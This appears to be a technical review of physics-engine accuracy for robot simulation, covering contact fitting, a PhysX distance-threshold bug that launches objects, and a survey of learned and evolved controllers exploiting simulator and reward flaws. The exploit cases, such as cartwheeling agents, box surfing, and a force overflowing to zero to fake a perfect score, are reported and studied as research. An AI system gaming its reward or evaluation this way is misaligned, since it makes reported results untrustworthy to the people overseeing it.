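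Neither the cube study nor the 2020 arm study reports a held-out test. That matters less for the cube, because three settings are too few to overfit 550 tosses, and the errors would probably be similar for more tosses of the same cube. The fitted friction coefficients are more worrying. Acosta and colleagues measured 0.18 by tilting the surface, but their search gave 0.10 for Drake and 0.36 for Bullet. Taken at face value, a cube sliding flat at 1 m/s would stop after 51 cm in Drake and 14 cm in Bullet, compared with 28 cm at the measured coefficient. (Bullet multiplies the coefficients of the two touching bodies, so its effective friction also depends on the table's coefficient.) The fitted friction probably compensates for errors in other parts of the contact model.

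The arm study fitted 31 settings to one task at a time, which leaves much more room for this kind of compensation. It also searched for a single group of settings for all ten tasks. ODE did best, with its summed error falling by 24%, from 2.30 to 1.74. When each task could have its own settings and engine, the sum of the lowest errors fell by 71%, from 2.11 to 0.62. Some of this difference comes from the freedom to switch engines and from the greater difficulty of searching for shared settings, but settings that suit one task evidently don't suit all the others.

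In *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) recorded one 3D-printed cube being pushed into another. They fitted MuJoCo's contact settings to three recordings of about 20 frames each and tested them on 14 held-out recordings with different starting positions. The average error on the test recordings fell from 1.14 to 0.73. The fitted settings therefore improved accuracy on new collisions between the same cubes, but almost two thirds of the error remained. Better fitting might reduce it further, since three short recordings are very little data.

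Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Rigid Body Contact Models*, removed measurement error by using tosses simulated in Bullet instead of real ones. They fitted MuJoCo to 275 tosses for each type of object and tested it on 110 others. MuJoCo's position error on the test tosses rose steadily as the cubes became bouncier. A neural network trained on the same tosses had roughly the same position error at every level of bounce, which suggests that the increase came from MuJoCo's contact model and not from bouncy tosses being harder to predict. The cause is less clear for rotation, because the neural network's rotation error also rose quickly.

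Settings fitted in one engine can also fail in another. In *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues recorded a two-armed robot handling five objects and replayed its commands in MuJoCo 3.10, PhysX and the GPU version of MuJoCo. They fitted the object settings in MuJoCo 3.10, then transferred them to the other two. These are the average position errors, in millimetres, for three of the objects before and after using the fitted settings.

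| | MuJoCo | MuJoCo on GPU | PhysX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 39.6 → 25.2 | 41.0 → 25.1 | 38.7 → 26.2 |
| Gum box | 12.8 → 12.2 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 11.0 → 11.5 |
| Sponge | 35.0 → 20.8 | 59.9 → 21.8 | 25.5 → 524.6 |

With the settings fitted in MuJoCo, PhysX went from the lowest error on the sponge to by far the highest, because the robot could no longer pick the sponge up. This is probably because PhysX has no exact equivalent of MuJoCo's soft-contact settings. The kettle settings transferred better, perhaps because they also included corrections to the kettle's shape and starting angle, which mean the same thing in any engine.

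Yang and colleagues then fitted the sponge separately in PhysX, and the error over the whole recording was 24.9 mm, close to MuJoCo's 20.8 mm. But the fit used only one part of the recording. It reduced the error on that part from 26.3 to 23.7 mm and raised the error on a later part from 27.3 to 29.6 mm. The researchers had looked at the later part during development, so it was not a fully independent test.

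A good fit doesn't show that the fitted values are physically right. With the other kettle settings fixed, MuJoCo's error stayed between 29.1 and 29.5 mm for every tested mass from 0.4 to 1.6 kg, so the recording provides almost no information about the kettle's mass.

### Current PhysX and MuJoCo without fitting

*GAUGE* avoids the problems of fitting by measuring friction and restitution in separate experiments and leaving the other engine settings at their defaults. It tests Isaac Sim, which uses PhysX, and Newton, which used MuJoCo's solver for rigid bodies, so it also compares PhysX with MuJoCo. The researchers repeated each real experiment 20 times. In the table, a value of 1 equals the typical difference between a single real trial and the average of all the trials.

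| Test | PhysX (Isaac Sim 6.0) | MuJoCo (Newton 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron falling onto a slope | 1.26 | 1.75 |
| Pyramids and wedges falling into grooves | 1.53 | 6.05 |
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 20.04 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.71 |

PhysX was more accurate than MuJoCo in all five tests, and on the slope and turntable it came closer to the average of the real trials than a typical real trial did. The gap between the engines was largest on the turntable. MuJoCo's frictional creep seems too slow to explain it. A small error in friction could have produced a very large error in position, because a cube close to its friction limit may either stay on the turntable or slide off.

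MuJoCo and PhysX both simulated the bouncing ball poorly, as Drake, Bullet and MuJoCo did the cube. PhysX, unlike MuJoCo, lets users enter a measured coefficient of restitution, but its error was still almost 16 times the normal variation between trials.

These results are good evidence about default settings, which many people use, but they don't show that PhysX would still lead after careful tuning. In Yang and colleagues' recordings, MuJoCo and PhysX differed by only a few millimetres on the kettle, the gum box and the separately fitted sponge, although gripping an object restricts its motion much more than letting it slide or bounce.

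### What has been measured for each engine

MuJoCo has the widest coverage, with tossed and colliding cubes, Cassie's landings, the Kinova arm, and the 2026 tests. It is also the only one of the five engines with a fully separate held-out test on real recordings, by Huang and colleagues. The evidence on Bullet comes from the tossed cube and the arm tasks, and the evidence on ODE comes only from the arm tasks.

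The good data on PhysX is recent. Acosta and colleagues tried Isaac Gym, an earlier NVIDIA simulator that runs on PhysX, but dropped it because they couldn't adjust how soft its contacts were. They called its accuracy on their data "quite poor" without giving a number. This assessment is out of date, since Yang and colleagues could set the stiffness and damping of finger contacts in PhysX directly.

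None of these studies tested Havok. The 2012 bouncing-ball results compare Havok with calculated heights rather than a recorded ball. The 550 cube tosses are public, so a licensed user could repeat that experiment in Havok. It requires no robot joints, only setting a cube's initial motion and reading its position and rotation.

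## The same overlap placed in PhysX, MuJoCo and Bullet

An engine can match recorded motion well on average and still go badly wrong in a single time step. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports many such steps in benchmarks that score robot policies by their success rate. In one episode, a policy named LingBot-VA put a 10 g can in a basket and let go. The can was drifting at 0.2 m/s, and the robot was not touching it. One 4 ms time step later, it was moving at 22 m/s. It flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

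The benchmark was RoboTwin 2.0, which uses PhysX 5.3.1 through the SAPIEN simulator. Video doesn't show what launched the can, because the launch takes one time step and falls between two camera frames. The researchers therefore built SimuGuard, which records the position, speed and contacts of every object at every time step.

### Finding a launch and replaying it

SimuGuard flags objects that suddenly speed up at a contact. The object must have touched another body within the last 40 ms, be moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and have changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms step. It must also travel at least 4 cm in the next 240 ms.

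Many ordinary events meet those conditions, such as a bottle dropping into a bin. SimuGuard therefore calculates the speed that gravity alone would have given the object, which is $\sqrt{2g\,\Delta z}$ after a fall of height $\Delta z$, and keeps the event only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast. For a 20 cm fall, the threshold is about 3 m/s. This check removed all 20 false alarms on a task where the robot drops bottles into a dustbin. A similar check discards objects that the robot moved indirectly, such as bread in a basket that the robot shoved.

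The checks compare speeds and don't measure the work done on the object, so five robotics engineers also looked at clips. They judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task physically implausible, and none of 20 other clips, although these included the fastest motion in episodes without a flag.

Finding the cause of a launch requires repeating the episode exactly, so that any difference in the outcome comes from the setting that was changed. PhysX can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies are touching, so SimuGuard rebuilds the scene and applies every recorded motor command from the start. Replays of 96 failed RoboTwin episodes, 2.42 million time steps in all, matched the recordings bit for bit.

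The researchers then replayed LingBot-VA's can episodes with one setting changed 0.1 s before the launch. These are the results for the 21 failures that contained an artifact. The can's median peak speed is calculated over those failures and 16 successes that also contained one.

| Change | Failures that became successes | Peak speed of the can |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts created only at very short range | 19 | 0.91 m/s |
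| Separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 18 | 1.39 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 | 3.72 m/s |
| More solver rounds | 12 | 11.20 m/s |

The speeds are better evidence than the successes, because some episodes evidently turn out differently after almost any change. With more solver rounds, more than half of the failures became successes even though the can still flew at 11 m/s.

### How a gap became an overlap

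Just before a typical launch, the colliding pieces of the can and the basket wall were a median of 15 mm apart. The can then moved less than 1 mm during the step, yet PhysX reported that the pieces overlapped, by a median of 21.5 mm across 99 artifacts.

The error comes from the way PhysX measures distance. It uses a standard method, GJK, that searches for the closest points of two convex shapes by building small triangles from the differences between points on one shape and points on the other. A triangle with all its corners nearly in a line gives no reliable direction, so PhysX discards it. For corners $a$, $b$ and $c$, version 5.3.1 discards the triangle if

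$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23} \approx 1.19 \times 10^{-7}$$

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the test depends on size as well as shape. For a right triangle with two equal legs of length $L$, it equals $L^4$, and PhysX discards the triangle if $L$ is below about 1.9 cm, even though the shape is perfectly good. This hardly matters for a games crate a metre wide. But researchers build a simulated basket out of many small convex pieces, and the wall piece that launched the can at 22 m/s measured 12 by 20 by 15 mm.

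Once PhysX discards a good triangle, the search can stop early and return points that aren't the closest. PhysX uses those points to choose a face of one piece, and it can choose one on the far side, pointing away from the other piece. Measured from that face, the other piece seems to be deep inside the first. The reported overlap equals the real gap plus the thickness of a piece, so a wider gap produces a deeper false overlap.

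Zhou and colleagues checked this explanation by running PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on 20 recorded false contacts, four from the can task and 16 from a task with stacked bowls. The code reproduced all 20. When they replaced the threshold with the much smaller one from PhysX 5.4.0, $2^{-46}$, all 20 disappeared, while four real overlaps kept their depth. With this threshold, the code discards a right triangle with equal legs only if those legs are shorter than about 0.35 mm.

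### Energy from removing an overlap

A false overlap would do little harm if the engine removed it slowly. PhysX removes it within one time step. To move a distance $p$ in a step of length $h$, a body of mass $m$ needs a speed and kinetic energy of

$$v = \frac{p}{h}, \qquad E = \frac{m}{2}\left(\frac{p}{h}\right)^2$$

Moving 21.5 mm in a 4 ms time step requires a speed of 5.4 m/s, and the median measured change was 4.36 m/s. Doubling the overlap or halving the time step would quadruple the energy.

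The can that reached 22 m/s had $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 22^2 = 2.4$ joules of kinetic energy, enough to throw it about 25 m straight up. One step earlier it had 0.0002 joules. The robot wasn't touching it, and a fall of a few centimetres would have supplied only a few thousandths of a joule, so essentially all of the energy came from the engine.

The formula doesn't set an upper limit on speed. In that episode PhysX reported an overlap of 27.5 mm. A speed of 6.9 m/s would have removed it in one step, but the can left three times as fast, probably because the solver overshoots. In a separate test with a 20 mm overlap, the can left at 4.2 m/s under RoboTwin's settings but at 11.9 m/s when the researchers raised the number of position rounds to 32.

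NVIDIA had already explained in its *Best Practices Guide* for PhysX, in a section called "Overlapping objects explode", that bodies created in overlap can fly apart because the engine tries to separate them in a single time step. NVIDIA recommends capping the separation speed, which it calls the maximum depenetration velocity. It also suggests more velocity rounds, which reduce the energy the correction adds. PhysX's split impulse is supposed to keep this energy out of the final motion, but RoboTwin runs only one velocity round per step. Zhou and colleagues tried eight and the can flew off faster, but they had also raised the position rounds from 10 to 32, so their test doesn't show whether NVIDIA's advice about velocity rounds works.

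### Three hundred cans in a basket

Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket at 300 random positions and angles in both PhysX and MuJoCo, without a robot and with the same masses, collision shapes and 4 ms time step. These overlaps were real, and 288 of them were at least 5 mm deep. The researchers counted a can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Distance | Time to remove the overlap |
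|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver rounds | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, separation capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, separation capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm | 169 ms |
| MuJoCo, default contact | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm | 38.6 ms |
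| MuJoCo, stiffer contact | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm | 10.6 ms |

At these speeds, the can leaves with about 0.38 joules in PhysX, roughly 250 times the 0.0016 joules in MuJoCo at its default. Making the can ten times heavier hardly slows it in PhysX, so the energy it gains rises sixfold, to 2.4 joules. An engine that sets the separation speed of two bodies from the depth of their overlap gives more energy to heavier ones.

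The percentages exaggerate some differences because many cans are close to the cut-off for being thrown. With separation speed capped at 1 m/s, 65% of the cans in PhysX still count as thrown, but the typical can moves 10 cm instead of a metre and a half.

MuJoCo is gentler because its contact spring spreads the correction over about ten time steps. The stiffer setting lowered the spring's time constant from 20 ms to 8 ms, the shortest that MuJoCo normally allows with a 4 ms step. With that limit overridden, the simulation diverged at both 4 ms and 1 ms. A shorter time step allows a stiffer contact, so 42% isn't the maximum for MuJoCo in general.

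Zhou and colleagues tested Bullet only in a simpler scene, with the can pushed straight down into the floor of the basket. This table gives the can's peak speed after release.

| Engine and setting | From 10 mm | From 20 mm |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 0.04 m/s | 4.20 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 0.24 m/s | 1.05 m/s |
| Bullet, default | 0.26 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| Bullet, ERP of 0.8 | 2.63 m/s | 10.22 m/s |

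Of the three engines, PhysX has the lowest exit speed at 10 mm of overlap and, at default or benchmark settings, the highest at 20 mm. Across the 300 random positions, its median exit speed similarly rose from 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm to 9.4 m/s for deeper ones. A developer who tests only shallow overlaps would conclude that PhysX handles overlap best.

By default, Bullet behaves almost exactly like MuJoCo. With a higher ERP, its overlap-correction setting, it throws the can more than twice as fast as PhysX does. According to the ERP formula, raising the ERP from Bullet's usual 0.2 to 0.8 should quadruple the can's speed, but the speed rose tenfold. So overshoot doesn't seem to be unique to PhysX.

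Bullet's defaults have also changed. Bullet 2.82 sets ERP to 0.2 and turns on split impulse, which has a separate value of 0.8. An older copy hosted by ROS (the Robot Operating System project) has the same ERP but turns split impulse off and sets its value to 0.1. Two people who report using Bullet's defaults may therefore have removed overlap by different methods.

### Capping the separation speed

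A cap on how fast overlapping bodies separate may not work if it is set too high or too low. According to the Unity game engine's documentation for *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, very large values can cause instability, and very small ones can leave the bodies stuck inside each other.

When Zhou and colleagues capped separation speed at 1 m/s for whole episodes, LingBot-VA's success rate rose on the can task but fell from 90% to 50% on a task that puts other objects in a basket, where only two of the 20 original episodes had an artifact. A second policy, HyVLA, fell from 95% to 45% on the same task. Ordinary contacts probably also rely on fast separation, so the cap affects them as well as the launches.

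Games developers have another workaround. *PhysX Best Practices*, written for the games engine O3DE, warns that an object intersecting the terrain "might rocket into space" and suggests turning off the persistent contact manifold, a store of contact data that PhysX reuses from one step to the next. PhysX then uses a different contact routine, which avoids most of the false overlaps. With the manifold off, LingBot-VA succeeded in 97 of 100 episodes on five container tasks, and only three episodes contained an artifact.

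### How often artifacts occur

The table gives the number of episodes with an artifact in four benchmarks. XR-1 and π0.5 are two more learned policies.

| Benchmark | Engine | Policy | Episodes with an artifact | Fastest launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | PhysX | LingBot-VA | 80 of 2,060 (3.9%) | 21.8 m/s |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | PhysX | HyVLA | 10 of 220 (4.5%) | Not given |
| RoboDojo | PhysX | XR-1 | 7 of 40 (18%) | 6.30 m/s |
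| LIBERO | MuJoCo | π0.5 | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 1.57 m/s |
| RoboCasa | MuJoCo | XR-1 | 5 of 300 (1.7%) | 1.19 m/s |

Artifacts are rarer and slower in the MuJoCo benchmarks, but the tasks, objects and policies differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison of engines. The RoboDojo figure is also uncertain, because when a researcher watched the flagged episodes from a larger RoboDojo run with eight other policies, only about 30% had a real artifact.

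MuJoCo reports false overlaps too. In one LIBERO episode it reported that a mug was 243 mm inside part of a microwave, while its own distance function gave 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s. Objects also start up to 37.7 mm inside the floor or table in 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states. Removing that depth in a single 2 ms step would require a speed of 19 m/s, but in MuJoCo the objects rose from the floor at no more than 1.38 m/s and came to rest before the policy began to act. MuJoCo's advantage here is in how it resolves bad overlaps, whether or not it produces fewer of them.

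PhysX can also throw objects after a real overlap. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 difficult contact scenes in MuJoCo and PhysX. By their measure, MuJoCo passed all of them and PhysX failed one, in which a heavy cube lands on a light one. The overlap reached 32 mm and the light cube shot out at 63 m/s, nearly five times the highest speed a fall in the scene could produce. The smaller threshold didn't prevent this because this time the cubes really did overlap.

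### Repairing the threshold

The repair works very well for false overlaps. Zhou and colleagues changed the one constant in RoboTwin's copy of PhysX and ran new episodes on the five container tasks.

| | Successes, original | Successes, repaired | Episodes with an artifact, original | Episodes with an artifact, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 12 | 0 |
| HyVLA | 269 of 300 | 290 of 300 | 40 | 1 |

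On 39 other RoboTwin tasks, LingBot-VA's successes barely changed, from 721 to 719 out of 780. So the repair helps on the tasks that had the artifacts without making the benchmark easier in general.

The researchers also report that the repaired engine ranks five policies in the same order as tests on a real robot. I find this much less convincing. Each policy had only 30 trials on the robot, and the top four scored 24, 23, 21 and 20. HyVLA came fourth both on the robot and in the repaired engine, where it succeeded in 94 of 100 episodes, one fewer than the third-place policy. But over all 300 of its episodes in the repaired engine, it succeeded 96.7% of the time, which would put it third.

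NVIDIA had shipped the smaller threshold in PhysX 5.4.0, but SAPIEN's later releases 3.0.0 and 3.0.3 still contained PhysX 5.3.1. Upgrading doesn't remove every false overlap. In RoboDojo, which runs PhysX on a GPU, the engine falsely detected an overlap between a test tube and the far side of a thin rack wall, and threw the tube at 4.31 m/s. The GPU code doesn't use the faulty threshold. When the researchers reran two similar launches on a CPU, the false contact disappeared.

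### Free energy that nobody was trying to use

These artifacts mostly hurt the policies. On the five container tasks, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained one. They also affected RoboTwin's scripted controller, which has the exact position of every object. On the can task, 16 of its 22 failures contained an artifact, and 13 of those 16 became successes when separation was capped.

A few launches may have helped the policy by luck, since a can thrown upwards sometimes lands back in the basket. LingBot-VA had 19 successes with an artifact on these tasks. When the researchers replayed them with a brief cap on the launched object's separation speed, 10 became failures. Some of those 10 may have failed because the replays used the recorded actions, so the policy couldn't adjust to the can's new position.

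Zhou and colleagues tested policies that were already trained and gave no reward for causing a launch. Their measurements show how much energy an engine wrongly adds after a deep overlap, but are little guide to how often a learner would discover how to exploit it. A learner would need an overlap that it can cause repeatedly and that pushes in a useful direction. A false overlap with a basket wall is a poor candidate because it depends on small details of position. A robot that can force its own foot deep into the floor has a better chance, and its foot weighs far more than 10 g.

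Settings and versions changed the results as much as the choice of engine did. PhysX went from throwing 91% of the cans to throwing none, and Bullet went from matching MuJoCo to being the most violent engine in its test. To judge how much energy a policy trained in PhysX or Bullet could have gained from overlaps, readers therefore need the version, time step, number of solver rounds and separation settings as well as the engine's name.

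Zhou and colleagues did not test ODE, but its documentation allows a rough estimate of the exit speed. The user guide gives a default ERP of 0.2 and recommends values from 0.1 to 0.8. For a 4 ms step and a 20 mm overlap, the ERP formula gives an exit speed of 1 m/s at the default and 4 m/s at 0.8. The real speeds could be higher, as Bullet's was. Users may be able to limit them, since ode4j, a Java version of ODE, has a setting for the maximum correcting velocity at contacts. The researchers did not test Havok either, and its correction method is proprietary, so there is no basis for even a rough estimate.

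## Reported cases of controllers exploiting each engine

The cans ejected from baskets in PhysX mostly lowered the policies' scores. When an artifact raises the score instead, training reinforces the behaviour that causes it. Researchers have published many accounts of such exploits, but most involve simulators other than the five engines or don't name the engine. The cases below that name one of the five all come from MuJoCo. Two PhysX studies nearly qualify, but neither describes a controller that clearly benefited from an artifact.

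The change that removes an exploit usually shows where the fault lies. If the exploit would still work in a perfect physics engine, the fault is in the robot model or the reward. If a shorter time step, more solver iterations or softer contacts would stop it, the fault is in the settings. If no setting stops it, the fault is in the engine's code or equations.

### Cartwheels in MuJoCo

HalfCheetah is a standard MuJoCo task in which a flat, two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward as fast as it can. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, used an automatic search to tune a learning algorithm on this task. Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled instead of running. They went so fast that MuJoCo warned of a "huge value" in the robot's acceleration and the simulation broke down. In one log, this happened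 after 40.42 simulated seconds.

The best cartwheeling agents scored about 50,000, while most running agents scored about 10,000. The reward at each of the 1,000 control steps is roughly the forward speed, so these scores correspond to average speeds of about 50 and 10 metres per second.

Lambert and colleagues call the cartwheel exploitative, but the engine may not have given the robot any energy. HalfCheetah weighs 14 kg, so at 50 m/s it has a kinetic energy of

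$$\tfrac12 \times 14 \times 50^2 = 17{,}500 \text{ J}$$

An episode lasts 50 seconds, so the motors need to supply only 350 watts on average. A single thigh motor delivers that much at its maximum torque of 120 N·m when its joint turns at 3 radians per second. The task has no air resistance, so a robot that rolls well can keep accelerating, and even a perfectly accurate engine might allow much the same cartwheel.

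Some of this speed may come from HalfCheetah's 10 ms time step. The robot's body is about a metre long, so at 50 m/s it spins at up to 100 radians per second and turns by as much as 57 degrees between contact checks. In that time, a leg can go from well above the floor to well below it, and the engine then has to push it out. Replaying the cartwheel with a 1 ms step, while measuring the work done by the motors, would show how much of the speed came from these pushes.

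One search method avoided the cartwheels that others produced with the same robot and reward in MuJoCo. It replaced agents that stumbled or fell with earlier ones that ran better, and an agent has to stumble before it can learn to cartwheel.

### Hide-and-seek in MuJoCo

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes teams of agents trained to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the play area. In response, the seekers moved a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box and "surfed" it to the shelter.

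Box surfing works because an agent can apply a force to itself even when it isn't touching the ground. If it grabs the box beneath it, the box moves too. A real person standing on a box can't do this, because any forward push on their body requires an equal backward push on the box. The designers' model of the agents leaves out the backward push. The fault is in that model and not in MuJoCo, since an exact solver given the same model would produce the same motion.

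The designers did not have to remove this exploit, because the hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter. The hiders also used another loophole, fleeing the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. The game deducts 10 points for going too far outside the area, ten times what an agent gains or loses in a normal time step.

Baker and colleagues also write in the accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, that agents quite often exploit either the environment or the physics engine. In one clip, hiders use the contact physics to get ramps out of the play area, and in another, seekers run at a wall with a ramp and launch themselves upwards. These are the most likely examples of real contact artifacts in MuJoCo, but it's impossible to tell from a clip whether the time step, the contact settings or the solver was responsible.

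Box surfing appeared only after 380 million episodes, about 270 million episodes after the hiders learned to lock the ramps away.

### Overlap in PhysX

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) used Isaac Gym, which runs on PhysX, to train a robot arm to insert pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. They warn that a learning agent can exploit inaccurately simulated collisions to maximise its reward. If a simulated peg can sink a millimetre into the wall of a hole, the hole is effectively much wider and the task is easier.

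Their remedy changes the learning algorithm and leaves the engine alone. In each episode, a program checks 1,000 points on and inside the peg and finds the deepest overlap, $d$, with the socket. It ignores the episode if $d$ exceeds 1 mm. Otherwise it multiplies the reward by

$$w = 1 - \tanh(d/\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how strictly to punish overlap. An overlap equal to $\varepsilon$ leaves 24% of the reward.

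With both parts of the remedy, the policy succeeded in 84.9% to 87.6% of trials, depending on how much overlap the researchers allowed in a successful trial. With only one part or neither, it succeeded in fewer than 40%.

This is strong evidence that overlap interfered with learning, but it doesn't show an exploit. A policy that succeeded by pushing pegs through walls should do well when every insertion counts and badly when only insertions with less than 0.5 mm of overlap count. The untreated policy did badly by both measures. But the reward also depends on how close the peg is to its final position, so the policy might still have earned partial reward by pressing the peg into the socket's side, which the success rates can't rule out.

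Pham (2026), in *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects*, describes another way a policy could score without doing the task. The thesis uses Isaac Lab to test policies on objects with hinges and drawers, while varying how the object files get their masses, friction and joint properties. In one test, the robot has to close a suitcase, but with one set of joint properties the lid slammed shut by itself at the start. A benchmark that checks only whether the lid is closed would count this as a success, and a policy trained on that suitcase could learn to do nothing.

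With another version of the file, the hinge was so stiff that the robot pushed the whole suitcase along without closing it. With a third version, the lid closed properly. The engine was the same each time, so the object model was at fault. The self-closing lid isn't an exploit either, because the policy did not learn to cause it.

### Evolved creatures

The best-known exploits are older and come from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best-scoring controllers with random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of them. None of the physics exploits it describes has a confirmed link to any of the five engines, but several involve artifacts that those engines can also produce.

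In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks. Some of them swam at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Sims's simulator used a simple Euler method, whose errors grew with faster motion. If it was explicit Euler, twitching helped because the energy gained per step grows with the square of the frequency. The energy of a part that oscillates five times as fast as the spring in the first section would grow by 25% per step instead of 1%.

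Sims's jumping creatures exploited a collision bug by knocking the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, which threw them into the air. Other creatures moved by hitting themselves with paddles, which worked only because the simulator handled momentum incorrectly. Sims patched the faults, and later creatures moved more plausibly.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that they were more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and when the engine pushed them back out, it added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator set the time step.

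A simple model shows how a long step can pay. Suppose the floor is a spring that pushes only when the engine finds a body below the surface, and $\omega$ is the natural frequency of the body on that spring. With semi-implicit Euler and no gravity, the speeds before and after a bounce are related by

$$\frac{v_{\text{out}}}{v_{\text{in}}} = \frac{\cos\left(\theta\left(\tfrac12 - s'\right)\right)}{\cos\left(\theta\left(\tfrac12 - s\right)\right)}, \qquad \cos\theta = 1 - \tfrac12 h^2\omega^2$$

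Here $s$ is roughly the fraction of a time step that has passed when the body enters the floor, and $s'$ is roughly the fraction that has passed when it leaves.

For $h\omega = 0.5$, a body that lands just after a step begins bounces off with 4.5% more energy, while one that lands 78% of the way through a step loses 4.3%. These gains and losses cancel out if bodies land at random moments, so a test that drops a few hundred balls might not reveal the error. A controller that learns to time its landings could gain 4.5% on every bounce and double its energy in 16 bounces. With a time step one tenth as long, the best-timed landing gains only about 0.04%.

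Two more cases come from programming errors. In the video game NERO, robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up vertical walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft gently as they landed on a ship. Some controllers applied a force so large that its value overflowed to zero, and the simulator scored this as a perfectly gentle landing. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once.

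In other cases, the physics engine worked correctly, but the score didn't measure the intended behavior. Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, and they evolved to grow tall and fall over. To evolve jumping, Peter Krcah rewarded creatures for how high they lifted the block that started lowest. Some evolved a heavy head on a long pole, kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and somersaulted, which scored nearly ten times as much as a real jump.

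### Sorting the cases by cause

The table lists the cases in which a controller benefited, grouped by the most likely fault. None of the accounts gives the engine's version number.

| Fault | Engine | Task | How the controller gained | How researchers noticed | What removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | Sims's own | Swimming | Drew energy from integration errors by twitching | Not stated | Patch |
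| Engine | Sims's own | Jumping | Knocked its own corners together | Not stated | Patch |
| Engine | Torque | Getting past walls | Wiggled up them | Robots walked up walls | NERO's developers closed the loophole |
| Engine | Feldt's simulator | Braking aircraft | Made the force overflow to zero | Near-perfect scores came too early | Not stated |
| Settings | Cheney's soft-body simulator | Moving across the ground | Shrank its body to get a longer time step | Not stated | More damping, larger bodies, new step rule |
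| Engine or settings | MuJoCo | Hide-and-seek | Used contact errors to move ramps and launch itself | Video | Not stated |
| Task or settings | MuJoCo | Running (HalfCheetah) | Cartwheeled | Warning in the log | A search method that replaced agents that fell |
| Model | MuJoCo | Hide-and-seek | Surfed on boxes | New strategy late in training | Opponents locked the boxes |
| Reward | MuJoCo | Hide-and-seek | Fled the play area | Not stated | Penalty for leaving |
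| Reward | Sims's own | Moving across the ground | Grew tall and fell over | Not stated | Time to settle before scoring |
| Reward | Krcah's simulator | Jumping | Somersaulted on a pole | Watching the creatures | Not stated |

The exploits most clearly caused by engine faults come from small or custom-built simulators. This may be because their developers had less time to find bugs, or because people who write their own simulator can trace an odd result to a line of code. A researcher who sees one in someone else's engine is more likely to change a setting and move on.

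Controllers may also exploit ODE, Bullet and Havok, although the table has no rows for them. *Simulating the Evolution of Soft and Rigid Body Robots* (Kriegman, Cappelle and colleagues, 2017) describes ODE as a well-used simulator. Evolutionary roboticists often see simulated robots "explode", an exploit in which a robot breaks its own joints to fling its main body forward at high speed. This requires joints that can separate, which is possible in ODE and in Bullet's Cartesian mode but not in simulations that use joint coordinates. Some of these cases therefore plausibly occurred in ODE, although the general accounts do not identify the engine.

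Early work on evolved creatures also used other engines. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures* lists several studies that followed Sims's. Two of the teams wrote their own simulators, and another used MathEngine, a commercial engine.

### Why the cases cannot rank the engines

MuJoCo has the most reported cases of the five engines, but it also has by far the most users. Lambert and colleagues describe it as the benchmark on which researchers test most reinforcement-learning algorithms.

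Few learning researchers use ODE, so the lack of reported exploits is only weak evidence that they are rare. The MuJoCo cases in the table come from two studies, or 0.06% of the 3,541 publications counted as citing MuJoCo in the 2024 review. Even if someone read all 143 publications that cited ODE and found no exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 143, or about 2%, at the 95% confidence level. That is 37 times the MuJoCo rate. Havok has almost no publications, so the absence of reports puts no useful limit on its rate.

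These rates are also accurate only if researchers notice and report every exploit. In the University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026), a supervisor describes a student's genetic algorithm for evolving robots. The graph of the best score over time rose and then levelled off, as it would in a successful run. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the robot exploiting a physics bug to fly away. The account doesn't name the engine.

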